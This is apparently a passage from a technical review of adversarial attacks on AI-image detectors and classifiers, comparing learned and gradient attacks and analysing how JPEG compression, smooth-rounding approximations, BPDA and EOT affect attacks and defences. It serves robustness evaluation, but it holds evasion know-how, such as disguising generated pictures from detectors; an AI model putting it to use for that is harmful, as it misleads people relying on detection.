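Tricker takes about 13 milliseconds whichever detector it attacks, because it doesn't run the detector. MIG has to compute gradients through the detector repeatedly, which is slow for D3 but fast for the much smaller GramNet. In a test on 2,000 pictures, Tricker would take 2.7 hours on D3, compared with 8.8 for MIG. On GramNet it would take 48 minutes, compared with 12 for MIG, and would break even only at 7,956 pictures.

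These figures use MIG, which is a slow attack. If PGD needed one second per picture on D3, the break-even point would be about 9,700. The formula also leaves out failed training runs and applies only if the detector never changes. Training all 20 of Awad and colleagues' networks takes roughly 47 hours at their average speeds. A developer who updates a detector has to repeat that detector's share of the training.

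### Transfer between generators and detectors

An attack network trained on one generator's pictures usually worked on pictures from the others, as long as the detector stayed the same. The clearest exception was D3 on BigGAN pictures, where the detector still had an average recall of 42.58% against networks trained on the other four generators.

The attacks transferred much less reliably to another detector. Networks trained against RINE cut GramNet's recall to 6.20%, but networks trained against GramNet left RINE's recall at 96.36%. Both figures are for pictures from generators that the attack had not trained on. RINE's recall was 95.98% without any attack, so the networks trained against GramNet did not reduce it. GramNet may just be fragile, since ordinary JPEG compression alone nearly disables it. An attack that has only learned to disturb GramNet's fine texture cues could leave the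 features RINE uses intact.

When the generator stayed the same and only the detector changed, average recall was 67.96% under Tricker, 51.1% under MuMoDIG and 45.8% under MIG. Tricker, the learned attack, was therefore the weakest of the three in this setting.

Learned attacks have done better on ordinary image classifiers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks at 16/255 on 13 ImageNet models, some of them defended. LTP, the best attack using a generative network, caused an average error rate of 75.07%. I-FGSM caused 27.7%, but GRA, a gradient-based attack designed to transfer, reached 67.9%. LTP trains its network to alter a picture so that a classifier's internal features change as much as possible, which may disrupt features that many classifiers share.

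The advantage nearly vanished on an adversarially trained model, where the error rate was 41.1% under LTP and 39.7% under I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including any the model would have given on the clean picture, so the attacks may have caused only some of these errors.

### Why surviving one learned attack is weak evidence

When PGD fails, a tester can add steps or restarts and try the same image again, but a learned attack may fail because its network is too small, stopped training too early, or trained against a different model. The networks trained against GramNet had the last problem. Anyone who tested RINE with those alone would have called it robust, although networks trained against RINE itself reduced its recall to 2.8% or less.

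The design of the attack matters just as much. HGD, a defence in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, removes noise from a picture before classifying it. At the same attack budget, it misclassified 1.4% of pictures under a learned attack called ADA and 97.3% under LTP.

A fair test of a defence therefore requires retraining the attack. The tester replaces f with the complete defended model, including any input processing, and trains the attack network from scratch while keeping the defended model's weights fixed.

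In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) ran AdvGAN with and without retraining against their own defence, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack on the defended model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17 | 76.32 |
| AdvGAN trained on an undefended model | 85.08 | 52.19 |
| AdvGAN trained on a PGD-trained model | 88.22 | 68.10 |
| AdvGAN trained on the defended model | 72.44 | 54.52 |
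| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62 | 45.79 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining the attack network on the defended model lowered accuracy by a further 12.6 points. But on CIFAR-100, the retrained network was a slightly weaker attack than the one trained on an undefended model, so it must have missed adversarial examples that the other one found. PGD was a stronger attack than every version of AdvGAN on both datasets.

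Baytaş and Deb also retrained AdvGAN against a CIFAR-10 model trained on PGD examples. Even the version of the attack that worked best reduced the model's accuracy only from 87.25% to 84.98%, while PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 45.29%. A tester who relied on the retrained AdvGAN would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. The usual control of running the attack on an undefended model would not have revealed the problem, because AdvGAN reduced that model's accuracy to 10.89%.

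Training several attack networks of different sizes, and checking whether longer training still helps, makes such a failure less likely but can't rule it out.

### Speed and diversity

The best reason to include a learned attack is that some real attackers would use one. Someone who wants to disguise a million generated pictures needs a detector only while training the attack network. Afterwards, they can run the network with little compute or give it to people who have never had access to the detector. Xie and colleagues found that AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds to alter 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while ten-step I-FGSM took 17.10 seconds.

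Speed also helps in adversarial training, where a developer needs new attacked images throughout. Baytaş and Deb argue that PGD produces too narrow a range of attacks, because it often pushes images in similar directions until they reach the edge of the budget. Their generator starts from random numbers and can produce many different changes for one image.

The evidence that this variety makes models more robust is mixed. In figures that Baytaş and Deb collected from other papers, the classifier from *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, trained together with an attack network, kept 52.12% accuracy under 100-step PGD, about seven points more than the PGD-trained model. Another method, whose training explicitly rewarded diverse attacks, kept only 38.39%. Baytaş and Deb's own CIFAR-10 model scored 69.02% under seven-step PGD but 48.62% under 100 steps, so the seven-step test alone would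 have greatly overstated its robustness.

A learned attack makes an evaluation usefully more diverse only if it fools the detector on images that the detector still classifies correctly after the other attacks. The results for RINE give some evidence that Tricker does this. RINE still recognised about 11.6% of generated pictures after PGD and at most 2.8% after Tricker, so at least 8.8% of the pictures fooled it after Tricker but not after PGD. Some of these may have fooled it only because Tricker could change individual pixels by more than 16 levels. Clipping Tricker's changes to 16 levels would show how many.

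## Why does it matter whether compression comes before or after the attack?

Compression applied after the attack alters the attacker's changes before they reach the model. If compression comes first, the attacker perturbs the compressed picture, and the changes reach the model intact. In the notation of the five conditions, attack-then-compress is f(C(x+δ)) and compress-then-attack is f(C(x)+η).

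### Who handles the picture last

When someone uploads an attacked image, compression usually comes after the attack. According to *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023), almost all social networks apply JPEG compression, so someone who alters a picture and posts it can't stop the site from compressing it.

A person may have good reasons for altering a picture. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) study people who make tiny changes to photographs of their own faces before posting them, so that anyone who later trains an image generator on the photographs gets poor results. The researchers assume that the site then compresses each picture at a quality between 50 and 95, so the protection only works if it survives the compression.

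Compress-then-attack describes an attacker who acts after the last compression. For example, someone might download a JPEG, alter the decoded pixels, save the result as a lossless PNG and submit it to a detector that accepts PNG. Malicious software on a phone could also change the pixels between the decoder and the model. If the attacker posts the picture to a social network, however, the network usually compresses it again, so the model's output is f(C(C(x)+η)), with compression before and after the attack.

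### What rounding does to a small change

*Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* (Cogranne, 2018) reproduces JPEG's standard step sizes, and at quality 75 two of the 64 steps for brightness are 20. JPEG rounds each frequency coefficient that has a step of 20 to the nearest multiple of 20, with thresholds at 10, 30, 50 and so on.

| Coefficient before attack | After attack | Change | Rounded values | Change after rounding |
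|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 47 | 3 | 40 and 40 | 0 |
| 31 | 29 | 2 | 40 and 20 | 20 |

Raising 44 to 47 crosses no threshold, so compression removes the change. But lowering 31 to 29 crosses the threshold at 30, so compression turns a change of 2 into a change of 20.

If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding thresholds 20 apart, a change of 2 crosses a threshold a tenth of the time. Rounding enlarges the changes that cross to 20 and removes the rest, so the average change is still 2.

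Fine patterns behave differently because most of their coefficients are close to zero, well away from the thresholds at −10 and 10. An attack that raises one of them from 1 to 4 has no effect after rounding. This fits Fardin and colleagues' measurements at quality 50, where at least 95% of the energy in the low frequencies survived, compared with 56.5% in the high frequencies. Their test was a proof of concept on four images, and the paper's claim that compression removes 60–80% of earlier methods' protective signal is hard to reconcile with a loss of 43.5% in the worst band.

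Fardin and colleagues argue that attacks designed without regard to JPEG put most of their energy into high frequencies. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *Feature Distillation* that the one-step attack FGSM spread its changes almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. They conclude that standard JPEG is unlikely to filter out such an attack, because it alters low frequencies only slightly. The two papers study different attacks, so both may be right.

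The size of the attack matters too. The cosine transform preserves the total squared size of a change, so if FGSM moves every value in a block by ε, the root mean square change in the coefficients is also ε. A change of one level is small compared with the brightness steps at quality 75, which run from 5 to 61, but with a budget of eight levels, many coefficients will cross a threshold.

### Pictures that were already compressed

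Suppose the picture has already been JPEG-compressed with a step of 20. Its coefficients are now multiples of 20, each 10 away from the nearest rounding threshold. If an attacker raises one from 40 to 47, a second compression with the same step returns it to 40. Only a change of 10 or more can survive. For example, a coefficient raised from 40 to 51 becomes 60. Liu and colleagues built a defence on this principle that compresses the picture once in the camera and again just before the model.

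An attacker who concentrates on one coefficient can move it by as much as 8ε, and the change must stay below half a step for the defence to remove it. The step must therefore exceed 16ε to remove every possible change within the budget. With the common budget of ε = 8 levels, that means a step above 128, but the largest standard brightness step at quality 50 is 121. Ordinary JPEG can't guarantee removal at this budget, although it will still undo many of the changes.

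A second JPEG compression has little effect only if it applies the same quantization step to the same blocks. Cropping one column of pixels shifts the grid, and the coefficients are no longer multiples of the step. Compressing an untouched JPEG again can still alter it slightly, because decoders round pixels to whole numbers. Si and Lyu (2025), in *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points*, prove that if a picture is compressed repeatedly at the same quality, it eventually stops changing, usually within a few rounds. Each rounding picks the nearest permitted value, so the rounding error can't grow, and it can take only finitely many values. If someone alters the picture after it has settled, compressing it again changes the altered blocks, and Si and Lyu use this to reveal tampering.

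If a tester starts from JPEG files, a test labelled "attack, then compress" may compress the images both before and after the attack, which makes small attacks easier to remove. The tester should therefore report the earlier compression.

### Compression after the attack

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran an early test of this order in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, then compressed the attacked images at JPG quality 75. The network, OverFeat, classified 58% of the clean images correctly.

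| Budget (levels out of 255) | Accuracy after FGSM (%) | After FGSM, then JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 48 |
| 5 | 11 | 26 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 |

Compression reversed much of the smallest attack but little of the largest. To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped, Dziugaite and colleagues took the changes JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the attacked image. At a budget of one level, accuracy fell to 7%. The recovery therefore depended on where JPEG made its changes, not just on their size. Shuffling also moves changes from detailed areas into smooth ones, where they may do more harm, so this control may slightly exaggerate how much location matters.

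The experiment has no accuracy score for images that were compressed but not attacked. With the smallest attack followed by compression, accuracy was still ten points below the clean score. Some of that loss may come from JPEG compression and some from what remained of the attack, but there is no way to separate the two from the published accuracies.

Both effects appear when a tester varies the JPEG quality. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) attacked small photographs and pictures of traffic signs, then compressed them by different amounts. As compression increased, the attacks at first succeeded less often, but beyond a certain point errors rose again, perhaps because of JPEG's own artefacts. The steepest improvement came at quality 100, where compression is extremely light. One of the attacks, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that produces an error, so almost any disturbance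 can undo the attack.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with MobileNet on ImageNet. Lowering the compression quality from 100 to 50 reduced FGSM's success rate only to 62%, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about 8%.

None of these attacks took the compression into account. An attacker who expects compression can choose changes that survive it, as the adaptive attacks in *Keep It Real* are designed to do.

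### An experiment with both orders

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues) compares the two orders on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 classified 79.26% of clean images correctly, and 23.38% after an FGSM attack. Compressing the images after the attack raised accuracy to 45.86%, while compressing them before it lowered accuracy to 8.46%.

Their explanation is that compression shrinks the set of images around the original that the model classifies correctly. A compressed image is then closer to the boundary with another class, so a smaller change can push it across. Compression after an attack can make the attack less effective by removing part of the change that pushed the image across the boundary.

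A simpler explanation for most of the difference between 45.86% and 8.46% is that compression disturbs the attack only when it comes last, after FGSM has designed the attack for the uncompressed image. If the image is compressed first, FGSM computes its gradient on the compressed image and nothing disturbs the attack afterward. This would produce a large gap even if compression left the model's decision regions unchanged.

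Comparing compress-then-attack with an ordinary attack is a better test of whether compression makes a picture easier to attack, because in both cases nothing alters the picture after the attack. The figures are 8.46% for compress-then-attack and 23.38% for the ordinary attack, which still looks like strong support for the explanation. However, the paper's tables list a different figure for the ordinary attack.

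### How large is the extra damage?

For FGSM on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 0.03, the main table lists 10.03% accuracy, but the text gives 23.4% for the same network. Another table lists 10.03% at a budget of 0.06. The main table's PSNR of 30.22 decibels suggests that its budget is correct, since changing every pixel value by 0.03 gives about 30.5 decibels, while changing it by 0.06 gives about 24.4. If 10.03% is the right baseline, compressing the images before the attack lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points rather than 15.

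The table that varies the budget is the most useful because it compares both attacks at equal budgets. It gives these percentage accuracies for ResNet-18.

| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10 | 38.20 | 3.90 |
| 0.04 | 22.80 | 19.50 | 3.30 |
| 0.06 | 10.03 | 8.46 | 1.57 |
| 0.08 | 4.50 | 3.80 | 0.70 |

The gap shrinks in percentage points as the attack budget increases, although Evans and colleagues write that it grows. It does grow as a share of the accuracy left after ordinary FGSM, from about 9% to 16%. The gap is small by either measure, and compression alone could explain it, since a model that loses four points to JPEG before any attack may well be four points behind after a weak attack.

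PCA and PatchSVD, two other ways of discarding detail, gave slightly smaller differences at every budget. If there is an effect, it isn't specific to JPEG's rounding.

Compressing images with JPEG before a PGD attack apparently protected two networks but not a third. On CIFAR-100, ordinary PGD reduced ResNet-18 to 0.01% accuracy, but PGD after JPEG left 4.73%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 0.12% and 8.91%. The vision transformer ViT-L/16 had 14.47% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 3.67% when JPEG came first.

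Unequal attack settings could produce either pattern. In the CIFAR-100 table, ordinary PGD has a budget of 0.03 on the ResNets and 0.06 on the transformer, while the listed default for PGD after JPEG is 0.02. The ImageNet table states no budgets, but under the defaults, PGD after JPEG has a larger budget and twice as many steps as ordinary PGD. This may entirely explain why ResNet-50's accuracy was 9.67% under ordinary PGD and 0.98% when JPEG came first.

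Evans and colleagues also tested six models trained to resist attacks, all at a budget of 8/255. JPEG followed by FGSM left accuracy 6.8 to 8.8 points lower than FGSM alone, and JPEG followed by PGD left it 4.5 to 8.2 points lower than PGD alone. These are the most consistent results in the paper, but they don't include accuracy under compression without an attack. If JPEG alone lowers these models' accuracy by about seven points, the attacks did roughly the same damage with or without compression.

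### Does compression shrink the correct region?

Evans and colleagues also measured the region directly. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they laid a grid of 61 by 61 points through the space of possible images, with the original at the centre. One axis followed the gradient of the loss, and the other followed a random direction at right angles to it. They compressed the image at every point and ran the classifier on the result. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the model classified a smaller share of the points correctly, and its average margin fell. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

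This is some evidence that compressed images have smaller margins. But the experiment changes each image before compressing it, so it measures f(C(x+δ)), and compression had raised accuracy when applied in that order. To explain why compress-then-attack does more damage, the experiment should centre the grid on the compressed image, without compressing again afterwards.

Averaging over images creates another problem. Suppose heavy compression makes the model misclassify 20 of the 100 original images, along with every point around them, and has no effect on the other 80. The average share of correct points falls from 100% to 80%, even though none of those 80 images has moved closer to a decision boundary. The grid would then be measuring only the ordinary loss of accuracy from compression.

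The grid also covers much smaller changes than the attacks make. Measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, it extends 0.35 from the centre along each axis, while FGSM with a budget of 0.03 moves a 32 by 32 colour image by about 1.66.

### The mathematical argument

Evans and colleagues support their explanation with an inequality based on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Writing m for the margin, L_f for the classifier's constant and L_C for the compressor's, they state that the distance r from the original image to the nearest error satisfies

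r ≤ m(C(x)) / (L_f · L_C).

A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the scores can change, so it gives a minimum distance to an error, not a maximum. A smaller margin therefore doesn't force errors to be closer. Suppose the margin is 6 and can fall by at most 3 for each unit of change in the image. An attacker then needs a change of at least 2 units, but if the margin really falls by only 0.5 per unit, the attacker needs 12. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) correctly states that the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, with a small correction factor, is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

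The argument still fails if the inequality is reversed. The reversed inequality would show that compression can reduce the distance guaranteed to be safe, but the actual distance could stay the same or even increase.

JPEG also has no useful Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that every Lipschitz function is continuous, and rounding is not. With a step of 20, a coefficient of 29.9 becomes 20 and one of 30.1 becomes 40, so a change of 0.2 grows a hundredfold. This ratio increases without limit as the two values approach the threshold from opposite sides. Away from the thresholds, a small enough change has no effect, so the constant there is zero and the formula would divide by zero.

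The inequality also concerns f(C(x+δ)), where the attack comes before compression, so even a corrected version would not apply to an attacker who acts after compression. Compression may still bring some pictures closer to a decision boundary, but this proof doesn't show it.

### A learned attack followed by JPEG

Awad and colleagues report the compression-only scores that most of these experiments lack. They compressed generated pictures at quality 75, with and without first applying Tricker, their learned attack on detectors, to them. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that each detector recognised.

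| Detector | Clean | JPEG only | Tricker, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 87.57 | 63.18 | 40.22 |
| GramNet | 93.54 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| RINE | 95.98 | 72.87 | 50.40 |
| SPAI | 84.34 | 83.75 | 37.89 |
| Mean | 90.36 | 55.07 | 32.15 |

Average recall fell from 90.36% on clean inputs to 32.15% on combined inputs. Compression alone accounts for 35.3 points of that fall, and the Tricker attack added another 22.9. Without the compressed-only score, a reader might blame the attack for the whole fall. With Tricker alone, average recall was 0.71%. A reader who saw only the attacked scores might therefore conclude that JPEG is a good defence, since it raised recall to 32.15%, and miss the recall lost to compression itself.

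The detectors differed much more than the averages suggest. JPEG compression alone disabled GramNet, so the attack could do little further damage. SPAI lost less than a point under JPEG alone and about 46 more when Tricker was applied before compression. A developer who uses GramNet should therefore deal with ordinary compression before attacks, whereas the attack is the main problem for SPAI.

JPEG probably weakened Tricker somewhat less than the rise from 0.71% to 32.15% suggests. The 0.71% comes from testing attack networks on pictures from the generator they had trained on. The scores after JPEG average each network's results over all five generators, four of which it had not trained on. Tricker was less effective on some unfamiliar generators even without compression. A fair comparison would use the same pairs of networks and generators with and without JPEG.

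The two gradient-based attacks don't have this problem, because they search for changes to each picture separately, and JPEG barely affected them. Average recall was 1.56% under MIG and 0.46% under MIG followed by JPEG. For MuMoDIG, it was 0.35% before compression and 2.78% after. Larger changes to the pictures might explain why these attacks withstood compression better on D3 and RINE, but not on SPAI, where MuMoDIG altered the pictures much less than Tricker did and recall was still only 10.81% after JPEG.

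### When the attack adds almost nothing

The compression-only score changes the conclusion when the attacker trains Tricker on one detector and uses it against another. Under attack, average recall on these unseen detectors was 67.96% without compression and 54.78% with it. Awad and colleagues describe this as JPEG improving the attack, but JPEG alone reduces recall to 55.07%, so the attack lowered it by only another 0.29 points on average.

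That small average combines opposite effects. RINE recognised 72.87% of generated pictures after compression alone. When a version of Tricker trained against D3 altered the pictures first, recall fell to 53.80%. When the version was trained against GramNet instead, recall rose to 79.61%, so the attack made the compressed pictures easier to detect. Excluding GramNet as a target, since JPEG disables it anyway, recall was higher with the attack than without it in six of the nine pairs of training detector and target.

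MIG and MuMoDIG did better against unseen detectors. After JPEG, they left average recall at 46.37% and 45.80%, about nine points below compression alone.

### Separating the effects

A tester needs four scores from the same inputs: clean (A), compressed (B), attacked (D) and combined (E). The cost of compression is A − B. The attack costs A − D on ordinary pictures and B − E when compression is also present. The interaction is the difference between those two costs:

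interaction = (A − D) − (B − E).

When compression follows the attack, a positive interaction means that compression weakened the attack, and a negative one means that the two together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. In Awad and colleagues' averages, Tricker causes a drop of 89.65 points alone and 22.92 points with JPEG, so the interaction is 66.73 points.

Subtracting scores can mislead when compression alone has already lowered them a lot. After JPEG, the detectors recognised only 55.07% of the pictures, so no attack could have lowered their score by more than 55.07 points. It helps to also report the share of detections that the attack removed. Tricker removed 99% of the detections on uncompressed pictures and 42% of those that remained after JPEG. Compression still weakened the attack, but by less than the difference in points suggests.

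Whether compression and the attack appear to interact can depend on the scale used. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, if FGSM lowered accuracy from 79.26% to 10.03%, it preserved 12.7% of the correct answers. JPEG followed by FGSM left 8.46% accuracy. If JPEG alone had lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, to 66.9%, FGSM would have preserved the same 12.7% share after compression, so there would be no amplification on this measure. On ImageNet, JPEG at quality 25 lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 12.6 points, although the quality listed for the combined attack is a milder 55. Without the missing CIFAR-100 score for JPEG alone, the experiment can't show whether compression amplified the attack.

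Results for individual images are more informative than any of these formulas. In an invented attack-then-compress test on 100 images, suppose the model gets 90 right when they are clean, 80 after compression, 20 after the attack and 55 after both. The tester could sort the images like this:

| What happened to the image | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong even when clean | 10 |
| Right when clean, wrong after compression alone | 10 |
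| Right after compression, and the attack never fooled the model | 15 |
| Right after compression; the attack worked until JPEG undid it | 40 |
| Right after compression; the attack still worked after JPEG | 25 |

JPEG compression alone made the model misclassify ten images. Of the 80 it still classified correctly after compression, the attack alone fooled it on 65, and compression undid the attack on 40 of those. The other 25 are the errors that the attack adds to those from compression alone. In real results, compression also sometimes corrects an answer that was wrong on the clean image, and those cases need their own row.

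Shuffling JPEG's changes, as Dziugaite and colleagues did, can then show whether the 40 recoveries required compression or would have happened with any disturbance of the same size.

In compress-then-attack, nothing alters the image after the attack, so the tester needs a different comparison. The tester should keep only the images that the model classifies correctly both before and after compression, so that damage from compression alone can't count as a successful attack, then attack both versions with the same budget, steps and restarts. A more sensitive test is to find the smallest change that fools the model on each version. If compressed images consistently need smaller changes, compression has made them easier to attack. If the changes are about the same size, any lower accuracy in the combined condition came from compression itself.

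## What happens when the attacker takes the compression into account?

In most of the tests where compression weakened an attack, the attacker had designed the changes for uncompressed pictures. An adaptive attacker includes the compressor in the search and looks for a change δ that makes the loss L(f(C(x+δ)), y) as large as possible, so the picture only has to fool the model after compression. PGD needs the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, but JPEG's rounding step makes that slope zero almost everywhere.

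### JPEG as a defence

Dziugaite and colleagues tested JPEG as a defence in 2016 because they suspected that an attack moves a picture out of the tiny part of all possible pixel grids that photographs occupy, into a region where the network has had no training. Most training pictures are JPEG files, so compressing an attacked picture might move it roughly back. Compression worked against their smallest attack but not the larger ones, and they called JPEG "far from a solution".

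*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG with other ways of processing a picture before classifying it. Two that worked especially well were total variance minimisation, which rebuilds a smoother version of the picture, and image quilting, which reassembles it from patches of clean pictures. The best defence stopped 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones.

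Guo and colleagues attributed this strength to random choices and to operations that have no useful gradient. These make it harder to find adversarial examples by following gradients, but they don't make such examples rare. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reduced the defence's accuracy to 0% with a root mean square pixel change of about 1.3 levels out of 255.

In 2017, Shin and Song (*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*) defeated JPEG as a defence by building a version of it with gradients an attacker can use.

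### Why rounding blocks the gradient

Most steps in JPEG compression are easy to differentiate. Converting the colours, averaging neighbouring colour values and applying the cosine transform are all weighted sums, so their slopes are constant. Rounding is the exception, because a tiny change to a coefficient has no effect on the output unless it moves the coefficient across a rounding threshold.

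The computer finds the slope for a pixel value by multiplying the slopes of all the stages between that value and the loss. If any stage has a slope of zero, the product is zero and PGD leaves the picture unchanged.

Shin and Song replaced rounding with a smooth formula. If u is a coefficient divided by its step size, and round(u) is the nearest whole number, the smooth version is

round(u) + (u − round(u))³.

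This is always within 0.125 of true rounding, but its slope is 3(u − round(u))², which is zero only at whole numbers. The table shows three coefficients with a step of 20.

| Coefficient | u | After true rounding | After smooth rounding | Slope of smooth rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.10 | 20 | 20.0 | 0.03 |
| 26 | 1.30 | 20 | 20.5 | 0.27 |
| 29 | 1.45 | 20 | 21.8 | 0.61 |

The slope is steepest for the coefficient of 29, which is closest to the threshold at 30. This helps the attacker, because a small increase there makes true rounding produce 40 instead of 20. The smooth formula therefore steers the attack towards changes that compression will enlarge rather than changes it will erase.

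The formula helps less on a picture already compressed with the same quantization table. The picture's coefficients are very close to multiples of the quantization step, where the slope of the smooth formula is close to zero, like the slope of rounding itself. Starting the attack from a random point moves the coefficients away from those multiples.

### An attack that survives several qualities

Shin and Song tested this attack on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used ten steps of iterative FGSM. They built the attacks with smooth JPEG but tested them with ordinary JPEG. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a budget of 1/255.

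| Attack designed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| No JPEG | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| Quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| All four | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

At quality 25, the attack that ignored JPEG lowered accuracy 8 points below the compression-only score, while the attack designed for that quality lowered it 47 points. Without compression, the second attack did little harm, leaving accuracy at 62.2%. Many of its changes were probably too small to matter until rounding enlarged them.

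An attacker who guesses the wrong quality does much worse. At a budget of 3/255, an attack designed for quality 50 left 0.6% accuracy at that quality but 45.9% at quality 25. To avoid depending on one setting, Shin and Song combined the gradients from all four versions of the model, giving more weight to the versions that the attack had harmed least. At a budget of 1/255, the combined attack was weaker at quality 25 than the attack designed for that quality. At 3/255, it left at most 10.6% accuracy in any of the four columns.

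The paper's headline result is a success rate up to 691 times higher than that of an attack that ignores JPEG. It comes from a targeted attack at quality 25 and a budget of 7/255, where success rose from 0.1% to 69.1%, or from one image to 691 out of 1,000. The 69.1% success rate is more useful than the ratio, which would have been about 346 if the attack that ignored JPEG had fooled one more image.

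### Running the real compressor forwards

Shin and Song's attack uses a smooth approximation of JPEG both forwards, to compute the loss, and backwards, to compute the gradient. The resulting attack may fool the approximation but fail against real JPEG. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this by running the real compressor forwards and using the approximation only backwards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which introduced BPDA, found that using an approximation in both directions was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

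The simplest substitute is no compressor at all. If C(x) is close to x, then raising a pixel value by one level before compression should raise it by roughly one level afterwards, so the attacker can treat the slope as 1. In practice, the attacker compresses the current picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the compressed picture, and applies the step to the uncompressed one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(C(xₜ)))).

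Here ∇L is the gradient through the classifier alone. To use this "identity" version of BPDA, the attacker must be able to run the compressor but doesn't need its code. The gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. They also don't show whether compression will erase a change or enlarge it.

A more elaborate substitute is a neural network trained to imitate the compressor. *Keep It Real* uses a U-Net, a network that takes in one image and produces another. It trained each U-Net on images paired with their compressed versions, and added noise to three of every four copies so that the imitation would also work on attacked images. The attacker can create these pairs by running the compressor, so this method doesn't require the compressor's code either.

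An attacker who uses a poor substitute will fail against a weak defence, and the failure will look like robustness. One way to check a substitute is to try it on a transformation that has an exact gradient and see how much weaker the attack becomes. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) runs this comparison on a defence that applies randomly chosen transformations to each picture. It compares exact gradients with BPDA, the identity, and a mixture that uses BPDA only where no exact gradient exists. The paper's own attack handles transformations such as JPEG with Shin and Song's smooth replacement.

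### Averaging over random choices

Some defences change the compression settings at random, and then even an exact gradient is correct only for one draw. The remedy is again expectation over transformation (EOT), this time with the gradient averaged over K draws of the settings:

(1/K) · Σ ∇L(f(tₖ(x))), for k = 1, …, K,

where each tₖ is a fresh random choice of transformation. Suppose a website compresses every upload at a random quality between 50 and 95. At each step, the attacker could draw ten qualities, compute ten gradients and follow their average. Changes that help at only one quality largely cancel out, while changes that help at most qualities remain. Each of the ten gradients still needs smooth rounding or BPDA, because averaging many zeros gives zero.

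Purifiers based on diffusion require this averaging because they add noise to a picture and then run an image generator that removes it, so the result differs every time. A compressor that always gives the same output for the same picture doesn't require it. *Keep It Real* tried both methods on one diffusion purifier. Using a U-Net imitation of the purifier, the attack didn't lower accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on 100 images was 68% before the attack and 69% after it, probably because the U-Net failed to capture how much the purifier's output varies.

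PGD with EOT worked much better, using true gradients through a less compute-intensive version of the purifier with nine denoising steps. The test began with 64 images that the model classified correctly. Between steps 50 and 100 of the attack, the model classified 28.1% of them correctly on average, but only 14.1% had never been misclassified at any step. The 28.1% is closer to the accuracy an attacker with a single attempt would face. An attacker who can keep submitting images until the random noise is favourable would do better, and 14.1% is a rough estimate of the model's accuracy in that case.

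Adjusting for images that the model got wrong before the attack brings the average to 19.9%. The paper's best learned compressor kept only 8.86% accuracy at the same budget and number of steps, although the paper describes the purifier's accuracy as only slightly higher. The purifier may therefore be considerably more robust, but 64 images are too few to say by how much. Even this small attack took two days on two A100 GPUs.

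### Learned compressors lose most of their advantage

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, April 2025) compared JPEG at quality 25 with two learned compressors, ELIC and HiFiC. ELIC is designed to keep reconstructions close to the original, and HiFiC is also designed to make them look realistic. The test images came from Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

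| Compressor | ResNet-50, attack ignores compressor | ResNet-50, gradients through compressor | ViT, attack ignores compressor | ViT, gradients through compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | – | 0.8 | – |
| JPEG | 98.6 | 21.8 | 64.6 | 3.7 |
| ELIC | 98.0 | 32.1 | 97.1 | 23.0 |
| HiFiC | 96.3 | 21.6 | 98.4 | 10.0 |

All three compressors protected the ResNet-50 almost completely against an attacker who ignored the compression. When the attacker used gradients through the compressors, accuracy fell by 66 to 77 points. Räber and colleagues say that learned compression remains substantially effective even against this attacker, but ten attack steps are far too few to support this.

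The same study shows how a weak attack can mislead someone choosing a compression quality. At 8/255, when the iterative FGSM attack ignored JPEG, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 15.3% at quality 95 and 98.5% at quality 25, so stronger compression looked like an excellent defence. When the attack used gradients through JPEG, accuracy was between 9.4% and 21.8% at all eight qualities tested.

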